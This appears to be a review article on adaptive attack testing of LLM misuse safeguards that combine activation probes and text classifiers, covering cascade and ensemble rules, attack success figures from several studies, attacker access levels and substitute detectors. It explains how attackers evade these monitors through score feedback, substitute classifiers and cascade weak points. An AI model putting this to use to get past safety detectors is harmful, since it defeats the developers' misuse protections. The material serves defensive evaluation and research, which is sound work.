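# Adaptive attack tests for AI systems guarded by both activation probes and text classifiers

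## Probes, text classifiers and how they are combined

Companies that sell access to large language models guard some of them against misuse with automatic detectors, which score conversations for harm and can cut off a response. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads numbers from inside the guarded model while it runs. A text classifier is a separate model that reads the prompt, the response or both. Several developers now use both together. An adaptive attack test measures how well such a system withstands human or automated attacks that are adjusted using information about the detectors or their reactions to earlier attempts.

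Developers add detectors because training a model to refuse does not work well enough by itself. A model may refuse a plainly worded request for help with a chemical weapon but comply when given a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report tests at Anthropic in which jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a Claude model with only its ordinary safety training, and less than 5% of the time after researchers added text classifiers.

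A detector is also easier to replace than a model. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded within weeks with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI pairs probes with other detectors. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that can stop an answer midway, alongside a scan of certain conversations for unsafe output. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that their work led to the use of probes for detecting misuse in the public versions of Gemini.

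### What a text classifier has to go on

Most text classifiers are language models, usually smaller than the one they guard. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic conversations that a language model writes from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what is and is not allowed.

An input classifier reads only the prompt. It can stop a request before the model generates any text, but it has no information about how the model will interpret the request. If the harmful part is scattered through a long and otherwise innocent prompt, it may become recognisable only when the model starts to answer. An output classifier reads only the response. It can catch harmful content however the user obtained it, but it may miss content that doesn't look harmful out of context, such as a response in coded terms.

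An exchange classifier judges the response together with the prompt that produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at Anthropic that first scores the prompt alone, then scores the growing response in batches as the model writes it. This version replaced separate input and output classifiers. It used about 50% more computing power than that pair because a larger model had to read the output, but paid testers found serious bypasses at less than half the earlier rate. An exchange classifier covers only one conversation at a time, so OpenAI also runs systems that look for patterns across conversations.

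### How a probe works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The activations carry what the model has computed about the text so far, and the model uses them to choose the next token. A probe uses the same activations to estimate whether the conversation is harmful.

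The simplest useful kind is a linear probe. At token $t$, it takes the activations from one or more layers and joins them into a single list, $\psi_t$. It multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds the products, and adds a constant $b$. The total is the logit $z_t$, which can be any positive or negative number. A sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, then squeezes the logit into a probability between 0 and 1:

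$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives about 0.95, and a logit of −3 gives about 0.05.

Scores for single tokens are jumpy, and one odd word could block a harmless answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore average the logits over a sliding window of $M$ tokens during training:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

In the reported tests, averaging logits over a window of about 16 tokens worked best. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8, the high token alone gives a probability above 0.999, but the window's average of −3.25 gives less than 0.04, too low to trigger a flag. Sixteen tokens in a row at a logit of 2 would give 0.88. In live use, the system instead keeps a running average that it updates with each new logit, because this requires storing only one number rather than the last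 sixteen.

Training also has to account for labels that apply to whole conversations, because a harmful conversation usually opens with harmless text. A probe trained to predict "harmful" from the first token onward would learn to flag ordinary openings. To avoid this, the training procedure weights each position in proportion to $\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Positions that the probe scores as harmless then hardly count. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation carries a heavy penalty, which suits a live system, where one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

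The main attraction of probes is that they need very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues work through an example with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. On their figures of 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each, a probe on every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 377 thousand operations per token. A separate text classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B, a small model by current standards, needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe adds so little because it reuses activations that the guarded model has to compute anyway.

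A probe's accuracy depends a lot on how it combines many token scores into one verdict. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them buried in very long prompts. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the long attacks, because the rest of the prompt diluted the harmful part. A more elaborate probe, which took the highest average over any ten-token window, missed 3%. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked at a broader target, conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. With thresholds that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones. The best language-model monitor caught 55% but used around a million times as much compute.

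In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (November 2026) replaced the linear probe with a small recurrent network of about 350,000 parameters, which carries a memory from token to token. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages in recorded sessions, against 72.7% for a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. This result complicates the view, usual until recently, that probes perform somewhat worse than text classifiers. However, the probe was trained on over a million labelled passages, so part of the gap may come from the data rather than from access to activations.

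None of these figures shows whether a probe is hard to fool on purpose. Anthropic argues that it is, because an attacker can steer what a model writes more easily than its internal representations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues were more cautious in an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. The attackers in that study had been working against other systems, and the researchers warned that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked.

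### Rules for combining detectors

A system with two detectors needs a rule for combining their scores into one decision, and that rule determines what an attacker has to achieve.

| Rule | The system blocks when | An attacker gets through by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either fires | at least one score is over its threshold | keeping both scores low |
| Both fire | both scores are over their thresholds | keeping one score low |
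| Weighted ensemble | a weighted average of the scores is over a threshold | keeping the average low |
| Cascade | a cheap detector passes the case on and a costlier one confirms it | satisfying the cheap detector, or else the costly one |

Blocking a request when either detector fires is the strictest arrangement, but it also blocks more harmless requests. If each detector wrongly blocks 1% of harmless traffic, the pair blocks between 1% and 2%, depending on how often their mistakes coincide. The rate can be far higher with more detectors. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) combined seven safeguards under this rule and measured a false-refusal rate of 83%. They had set each adjustable detector to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, but the harmless prompts in their tests came mostly from sets that resemble harmful prompts, and the 1% rate did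 not hold on them.

A system that blocks only when both detectors fire never blocks more harmless traffic than either detector would alone, but an attack succeeds if it evades either one.

A weighted ensemble is a compromise between these. With logits $z_1$ and $z_2$ and a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the combined score is $\alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2$. A very high score from one detector can outweigh a slightly low score from the other, and two moderate scores can together be enough to trigger a block. Combining scores helps most when the detectors make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely on recorded jailbreak attempts than two text classifiers did, and that the probe-classifier ensemble let the fewest attacks through.

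A cascade mainly saves money. Its cost per conversation is $C_1 + f C_2$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the cheap and the costly detector and $f$ is the fraction of traffic passed on. The cheap detector can raise many false alarms, since each one uses some computing power but does not annoy anybody. In the simplest version, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues studied, anything the cheap detector does not pass on counts as harmless, so a conversation is flagged only if both detectors fire. On a fixed set of test prompts, this version sometimes beat the costly detector alone, because the cheap one filtered out some of the costly one's false alarms. The researchers doubted that the advantage would survive real attackers, who need only find prompts that the weaker detector reliably misses.

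Other cascades close some of that gap. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe score. Their system allows everything below the lower one, blocks everything above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. In their tests, the language model judged fewer than 10% of cases, and the combination made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

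### Anthropic's production system of January 2026

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines a cascade with an ensemble. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on that model's activations scores every exchange as the answer takes shape. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to an exchange classifier, a version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 with extra training for the task. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic. The decision then rests on both detectors:

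$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system blocks an exchange when the final logit is above zero. If the probe logit is 4 and the classifier logit is −2, the final logit is 1.3 and the system blocks the exchange, although the text classifier's logit alone corresponds to a 12% chance of harm. If the probe logit were 1, the final logit would be −0.35 and the system would let the answer through.

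A harmful answer can reach the user in two ways. The probe's score may stay under the escalation threshold throughout, so that the text classifier never runs. Or the exchange may go to the second stage, where the weighted sum comes out too low. A test that attacks only the probe or only the text classifier will miss how the two interact.

The savings come mostly from the first stage. Anthropic had earlier built a cascade with a small language model in that position. The small model had to read everything, and it accounted for about 77% of the total cost even though only a tenth of traffic went further. The probe makes that share nearly vanish. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare four systems, taking the computing cost of the old pair of input and output classifiers as 100:

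| System | Relative computing cost | Share of production queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4 with this system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running the model. The system also held up best of the four in paid attack tests.

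Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 for the original system to 0.05%. Compared with the newer implementation in the table, the drop is about a third. The cascade without a probe refused even fewer queries. The four systems guarded different Claude models at different times, so small differences between their refusal rates may mean little.

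### Thresholds and attack success rates

Every detector needs a threshold, and lowering it catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless traffic. The thresholds in use are called the system's operating point, which researchers usually report as the share of harmless traffic that the system blocks.

Attack detectors are calibrated on harmless traffic because it is plentiful and fairly stable, whereas nobody has a representative sample of future attacks. Almost all traffic is harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can block many legitimate conversations. For a service with ten million conversations a day, a 1% rate would wrongly block 100,000 of them. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weight false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Fixing the false-alarm rate also makes comparisons between detectors fair, since any detector can catch every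 attack by blocking everything.

For their tests on recorded jailbreaks, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set each detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. They then ran the finished production system in a shadow deployment, scoring live Claude traffic through December 2025 to count what it would refuse. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries in its announcement, but the measurement covers all production traffic, including any real misuse.

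A percentage like this is hard to interpret without knowing what traffic it was measured on. Alfano and colleagues allowed their probe to flag up to 5% of harmless sessions, fifty times the WildChat figure, but they had picked sessions that were hard to tell from misuse. Operating points also differ by design. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a "safety margin", blocking many requests that it knew were probably harmless and sending them to a weaker model. According to the launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch, so nearly one in twenty could have had one. Two months later, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained classifier cut the switches on biology questions by about 85%. An attack result from June therefore describes a different system from the one people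 used in August, although both were called Fable 5.

The usual measure of attacks is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of target questions on which at least one attempt succeeds. These can differ widely. For example, if an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 harmful questions, and succeeds exactly once on 50 of them and never on the rest, the success rate is 5% per attempt and 50% per question. A reported rate must therefore be labeled as per attempt or per question.

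Many published rates come from a static benchmark, a fixed set of attack attempts that researchers collected without feedback from the system under test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses such a set, made up of about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges that human testers had produced earlier. The best linear probe let about 1.4% of them through, nearly matching the text classifier built on Haiku 4.5. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the detector fired at any point in the answer, even though much of the harmful content might already have appeared, and they note that the true rate may be higher as a result.

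A benchmark built from skilled attackers' attempts is an adaptive test of a defence only if the attackers were adapting to that defence. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that testers from the security company Gray Swan had tailored to Reflection AI's model Beam, and estimated that the probe would cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The testers had adapted to the model, but the replay gave them no chance to react to the probe.

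## What makes an attack test adaptive

The replayed attacks on Beam were adapted to the model but not to the probe, so calling a test adaptive means little unless you say what it adapts to.

### Knowledge and feedback

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) formally defines adaptive attacks for a family of detectors, $\{D_k\}$, that share a design but differ in a setting $k$, such as a secret key. An attack is adaptive to the family if the attacker, while building it, queries some member $D_{k'}$ and uses the returned score or decision to generate or select attempts. It is non-adaptive if its construction does not depend on any member's output.

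An attack still counts as adaptive if the attacker practises on a home-made copy of the detector instead of the one in service. The attacker doesn't have to write new prompts either. Running a list of old jailbreaks past the copy and keeping those that get through is an adaptive attack.

The idea of an adaptive attack comes from research on defending image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner found that one detector caught 98% of altered images made to fool only the classifier, but none of those made to fool both the classifier and the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defined an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the defence is final, using knowledge of how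 it works. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues added that running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because other researchers had tuned those settings to other defences.

Under the 2018 definition, a test is adaptive if the attacker knows about the defense. The 2026 definition requires feedback from the defense, so a test can meet one definition and not the other. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) describes an automated tester that received a written description of a probe but no scores for its submissions. That tester is adaptive under the 2018 definition but not under the 2026 one.

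Learning from earlier attempts and knowing how the defence works can each make an attack more successful, so there is good reason to count both as adaptation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested a defence called MELON, which runs a model twice and compares its actions. With one open model, a fixed attack succeeded in 23% of scenarios. An automated search that learned only from the results of its own attempts reached 76%, and 95% when it also had details of how MELON works.

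### Refusals, single detectors and whole systems

An attacker who rewords a request until the model stops refusing is adapting to the model's safety training. This can happen with no detector present, and Aremu and colleagues do not count it as adapting to a detector. In their experiments, an activation probe set to flag 1% of harmless responses missed 75% of the harmful responses produced by an automated search that checked only whether the model complied. When the search also used a second, separately trained probe, the original probe missed 93%.

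Adapting an attack to one detector may do little against another. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. At thresholds that flagged 5% of harmless inputs, a probe caught every plain injection and an off-the-shelf text classifier caught 62.5%. After the researchers optimised the input against the probe, the probe caught 47.5%, but the text classifier still caught 60%.

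The effect on a system with both detectors depends on how it combines them. If it blocks whenever either detector fires, it would stop at least 60% of the optimised attacks. If the text classifier checks only what the probe flags, the system would stop at most 47.5%. We can't use these figures to predict how well an attack optimised against both detectors would do, because this attack was not optimised to lower the text classifier's score.

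To adapt to the whole system, an attacker has to respond to the combined decision, which in Anthropic's production system includes both the escalation step and the weighted sum. Alotaibi and Ahmed similarly distinguish between attacking each of their seven safeguards separately and attacking the full stack. Separate attacks show which harmful requests can get past each safeguard, but they don't predict what an attacker can achieve against the stack. The stack can be easier or harder to attack than those results suggest, because some safeguards change the prompt before it reaches the next one. The result also depends on the order of the safeguards, so a reordered stack needs a new test.

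Their results also show how much the outcome can depend on which part is attacked. With the main model they tested, a probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts but none of 100 optimised ones. The text classifier blocked 98 of the plainly worded prompts and 96 of the optimised ones.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute tested an open-source classifier pipeline. They reported success rates of 0% for standard attacks, 71% for an attack designed for the pipeline's layers, and 33% without access to the target.

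### Borderline cases

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* requires an adaptive attack on a modified defence to take the modification into account. Anthropic's recorded jailbreak exchanges are therefore static tests of the probe-classifier ensembles that researchers later scored with them, no matter how well the testers had adapted to the systems they were attacking at the time.

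With a fixed set of attacks, the defender can even end up adapting to them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the weight between each pair of detectors to minimise the attack success rate on the same recorded attacks that they used for the comparison. This probably made little difference for the probe and text classifier, since equal weights did almost as well. The researchers also excluded exchanges from testers whose work had gone into training the classifiers. They also had people attack the finished system live for an estimated 1,736 hours.

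An attack developed on a substitute and then used on the target is adaptive by the formal definition, but the benefit depends on how closely the two resemble each other. If a company uses a text classifier that anyone can download, attackers can practise on an exact copy. A separately trained probe was also a good substitute in the tests by Aremu and colleagues, as the rise from 75% to 93% shows.

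The same approach backfired against two text classifiers, LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard. The researchers used a smaller version of Qwen3Guard as the substitute for both. The share of harmful responses that got through fell from 90% to 85% for LlamaGuard and from 88% to 79% for Qwen3Guard. It is also debatable whether a Qwen3Guard model belongs to the same "family" as LlamaGuard, which a different company built, because the definition doesn't specify what counts as a family.

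Aremu and colleagues designed their detector so that attackers would struggle to build a good substitute for it. They fine-tune the guarded model so that its activations on harmful responses line up with a secret, randomly chosen direction, and the detector measures that alignment. Attacks developed against a detector with one secret direction got past detectors with other directions 37% of the time on average, which the researchers present as evidence of robustness to adaptive attackers. But the non-adaptive version of the same search got past their detector 68% of the time. A real attacker could use that version, so 68% seems the more relevant figure. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to verify that their adaptive attacks outperform all others, a check that this adaptive attack would have failed.

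An attack is adaptive if the tester uses feedback from earlier attempts to choose the next one, even if that feedback is only "blocked" or "answered". If the tester can't tell whether the model refused or a detector blocked the attempt, adapting to refusals is in practice the same as adapting to the detector.

Feedback on outcomes alone can substantially raise an attack's success rate. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with procedures that revised each attempt after observing its outcome. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

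A tester can adapt to a detector through feedback only if the detector's decision affects what the tester sees. Some detectors silently flag conversations for later review, which is the setting Aremu and colleagues assume. The tester then cannot tell from an answer whether the detector fired, so someone who can query only the live system cannot adapt this way.

An attacker retrained for each defence is the easiest case to classify as adaptive. Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to attack several defences, giving it knowledge of each defence through the methods section of the paper describing it, and feedback through a score after each attempt. But such an attacker is adaptive only to the defence it trained against, and its old prompts become a static set once the defence changes.

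In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences for image classifiers from leading machine-learning conferences. The original papers had tested almost all of these defences with attacks meant to be adaptive, but many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen using only well-known tools.

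### *The Attacker Moves Second*

By 2025, much research on language-model defences had gone back to testing against fixed attack sets, or against generic automated attacks run with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, asked how published defences would perform against attackers who adapt to a defence's design and use considerable resources.

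The researchers chose twelve defences. Three rely on special wording in the prompt, three on training the model against known attacks, four on separate detectors, and two on a secret the attacker supposedly does not know. Some target jailbreaks, but most target prompt injection. They generally followed each defence's original evaluation, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

The attacks came from four families. One uses gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the model's output. Another trains an attacker model by rewarding it for success. A third runs an evolutionary search, in which a language model proposes variations and the best go on to the next round. In the fourth, people devise the attacks themselves. For each defence, the team ran only the types of attack it expected to work.

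The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the twelve defences, although the originally reported rates were mostly near zero. The rate for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The lowest rates were 71% against PIGuard, a detector, and a little over 80% against Data Sentinel, one of the defences that use a secret.

The human attacks came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the model's actions and learn whether each attempt had worked, but the organisers did not tell them that a defence might be present. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans because it compares up to several hundred people with one run of the search.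 Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The four detectors, all text classifiers for prompt injection, come closest to a system with probes and text classifiers. The table shows the share of test scenarios in which an attack worked, first for a fixed template from the benchmark and then for the evolutionary search. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario and received the detector's confidence score.

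| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The Protect AI row leaves out some tasks that the detector made impossible, which may explain why its last figure is higher than the one for no detector. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard running, against 74% without a detector. The results also depend a lot on the guarded model. The headline figure of over 90% is for the detectors with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none of them did that badly with GPT-5 Mini.

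None of the twelve defences used an activation probe as a detector, so none combined a probe with a text classifier. The nearest is Circuit Breakers, which changes a model's internal representations through training but does not score conversations. Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks kept working when several guardrails were combined, but they also say they evaluated each defence in isolation, and they list only experiments on single defences. At least three of the four detectors were small models based on BERT, a 2018 design, and were much weaker than the classifiers that guard current commercial systems. The study is strong evidence against trusting a low score on a fixed attack set, but it does not measure how well a probe and a modern text classifier work together.

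### Reproducibility and the tester's skill

A common objection to adaptive tests is that their results are hard to reproduce and depend on who does the testing, and there is plenty of evidence for this. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the same text classifier with two automated methods that both took the classifier into account. One succeeded 3% of the time and the other 19%, even though the second had about a thirtieth of the search budget. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports adaptive success rates of up to 50% against a group of defences that includes PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues reached 71%, 95% and 96% against those three. The guarded models and the attacks both differed, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen cases that nobody can fully automate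 adaptive attacks, because each attack must be carefully tuned to the defence.

Static benchmarks are more repeatable than adaptive ones, but not perfectly so. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran identical prompts under settings that should have removed all randomness, 6.3% of responses differed. When their automated grader judged the same text twice, its verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed in 4.7% of cases.

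More importantly, a static score measures how often the system stops a particular list of attempts, whereas an adaptive test measures whether someone who is trying to get through can find a way. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. In the GPT-5 Mini results above, the fixed attack gave 0% in every row, including the one with no detector, so even repeated measurements could not have distinguished a good detector from a useless one.

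The tester's skill also matters more when an attack fails than when it works. If an attack works, others can check it by rerunning it on the same system. Tramèr and colleagues offered their code or examples to the researchers behind all thirteen defences. The researchers behind twelve of them acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group did not reply. If an attack fails, the defence may be strong or the tester may have missed something, and rerunning the same attempts cannot show which.

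Some of the difficulty is avoidable. Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to release their code and trained models, and mention an earlier review in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them. Researchers can also standardise the attacker. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, fixes 21 scenarios, the attacking models and the scoring, but lets the attacker react to each response. Others can then repeat the procedure even if the individual prompts differ. However, developers may start tuning their defences to the standard attacker. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating automated attacks as a target, and regard surviving them as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

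## What the attacker knows and can access

An adaptive test has to specify its attacker, because someone who can see a detector's scores has an easier job than a customer who sees only refusals. Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the system's design, the detectors' training data, the thresholds, and the harm policy (the developer's rules for what to block). Access is what the attacker can query and what those queries return.

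An attacker may know a lot about a defence but have little access to it, or the reverse. Aremu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about their detector except its secret key but cannot query the deployed detector. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest had live access to the defended models but no information about the defences.

An attacker who knows the design knows which layers of defense exist, what each one takes as input and how the system combines them. Developers publish much of this information. *Constitutional Classifiers++* even gives the weights Anthropic's production system uses to add the probe and text classifier scores.

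An attacker who has a detector's training data can build a similar detector, but keeping the data secret may not help much. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, probes for harmful replies came close to their best accuracy after training on only 80 conversations, all written by a language model. An attacker who can read the guarded model's activations could produce that much data in an afternoon and train a probe on it, though that probe might not make the same mistakes as the original.

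An attacker who knows the thresholds knows how low a score must be, but this is useful only if the attacker can see or estimate scores. The attacker can learn from the harm policy which content is prohibited. The policy also keeps testers from claiming success with content that the developer means to allow.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares attacks based on a probe's design with attacks selected using its scores. On a Llama model, the probe caught every attack of two kinds designed around the short stretch of text it reads, but only 65% of the attacks a search had selected for low scores. On a Mistral model, the probe caught none of the adaptive attacks, so seeing its scores gave the attacker no further advantage.

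### The ladder of access

The table lists six levels of access, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| The attacker has | What this gives against the text classifier | What this gives against the probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The design only | Enough to build a similar classifier from a public model | An idea of how the probe works, but no way to compute its score |
| The final verdict | Whether the whole system blocked the attempt | The same |
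| A verdict per layer | Whether the text classifier objected | Whether the probe objected |
| Scores | How close the attempt came to passing | The same |
| The guarded model's weights and activations | Nothing direct | Enough to train a similar probe and compute gradients through it |
| The detectors' own weights | An exact copy to run offline | An exact copy, usable only with the guarded model |

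If a system blocks two attempts, an attacker who sees only the verdicts can't tell which came closer to passing. For example, suppose the system uses Anthropic's weights, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the text classifier, and blocks anything with a final logit above zero. One attempt gets a probe logit of 4 and a classifier logit of 2, for a final logit of 3.1. A reworded attempt gets 1 and 3, for a final logit of 1.9. The system blocks both, but an attacker who sees the final logits can tell that the rewording helped. An attacker who sees the separate logits can also tell that the rewording lowered the probe's logit but raised the text classifier's.

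An attacker who sees each layer's verdict knows which detector to work on next. In a weighted ensemble, however, no single layer blocks an exchange on its own. Per-layer verdicts from Anthropic's system would reveal at most whether an exchange reached the second stage.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues classify an attacker's access by how far the attacker can query the components separately and whether each component returns only a verdict or can be fully inspected. They advise developers to make all refusals look alike, so that users cannot tell which component flagged a request. They also recommend running every stage even after an earlier one has flagged the request, because response times can reveal which one did. In a cascade, the same reasoning would mean running the compute-intensive detector on all traffic. Anthropic's production system runs it on about 5.5%, so that stage would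 need about eighteen times as much compute.

### Why a probe is harder to copy

A text classifier reads the prompt and the response, which the attacker already has. Anyone can train or download a substitute classifier and practise on it. The substitute may be a poor copy, as the Qwen3Guard substitute was in the tests by Aremu and colleagues, but practising on it uses no live attempts and the provider cannot see it.

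A probe takes the guarded model's activations as input, and an outside user of a closed model cannot see them. Without the activations, an attacker cannot compute the probe's score or its gradients, even with a stolen copy of the probe's weights. The attacker has to send every attempt to the live system and guess the probe's output from the system's decision, which may also reflect the text classifier's output.

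If a system uses both a text classifier and an activation probe, an outsider can prepare attacks on the classifier in private but has to develop attacks on the probe where the provider can observe them. A test meant to represent outsiders should let testers build a substitute text classifier, because otherwise it will make the system look stronger than it is. Testers should not get probe scores, since that would make the system look weaker than it is.

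Practice on a text classifier may also help an attacker evade the probe, because the two detectors are not fully independent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic trained a probe to match scores that a text classifier had given to the training conversations, so the probe learned in part to reproduce that classifier's judgement. The researchers did not test how often attacks developed on a text classifier alone would also get past the probe.

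### Open weights and substitutes

Publishing a model's weights removes the probe's advantage, because anyone with the hardware to run the model can then read its activations and train a probe on them. They can also run the model without any detectors, so the detectors matter only against people who rely on a hosted version. A closed product built on an open base model is an intermediate case. The developer's further training changes the activations, so a probe trained on the public base model is only an approximate substitute for the developer's probe.

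An attacker with no version of the guarded model can develop attacks on a different one, but both the jailbreak and the evasion must then work on the guarded model. Aremu and colleagues developed attacks on Mistral-7B and sent them unchanged to Qwen2.5-7B. Depending on the type of attack, 12% to 32% drew a harmful response from the ordinary, unmonitored model. When the researchers used a fine-tuned version monitored by their own detector, 0.2% to 13% drew a harmful response and escaped detection. That detector relies on a secret key, so more attacks might succeed against an ordinary probe.

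*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends that testers use at least three substitutes, including one that represents inputs much as the target does and one that represents them very differently. Picking the most robust substitute may not help. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with ten image classifiers, ranging from weak to strong, as substitutes. The correlation between a substitute's robustness and the success of attacks developed on it was between −0.5 and 0.5 for all nine attack methods. With only ten substitutes, these results are compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one.

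Attacking several substitutes at once may not help either. Aremu and colleagues looked for attacks that got past four versions of their detector, each with a different key. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates got past all four. Of those 16, 6 also got past a fifth version, which is about the same rate as for attacks developed against a single version.

A developer, unlike an outside attacker, can measure how often a substitute detector agrees with the real one. Reporting this agreement rate makes test results based on substitutes much easier to interpret.

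### A prompted language model against a probe

An attacker without gradients can still do well if they can see the probe's verdict. Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, tested a probe for detecting high-stakes conversations that followed the design of McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues. The probe read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and did well on ordinary test data.

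The attacker was an ordinary language model with written instructions, including a one-line description of what the probe detects. It wrote five conversations per round for 20 rounds. Depending on the task, it had to write either high-stakes conversations that the probe would miss or low-stakes conversations that would set the probe off. A second language model judged whether each conversation was high-stakes. After every round, the attacker saw which conversations had succeeded, with brief reasons, along with the full history of earlier rounds. It had no access to gradients or activations and no training for the task.

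The table shows the share of each attacker's conversations that fooled the probe.

| Attacker | Missed high-stakes, round 1 | Missed high-stakes, rounds 11–20 | False alarms, round 1 | False alarms, rounds 11–20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 63.6% | 20.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 21.6% |
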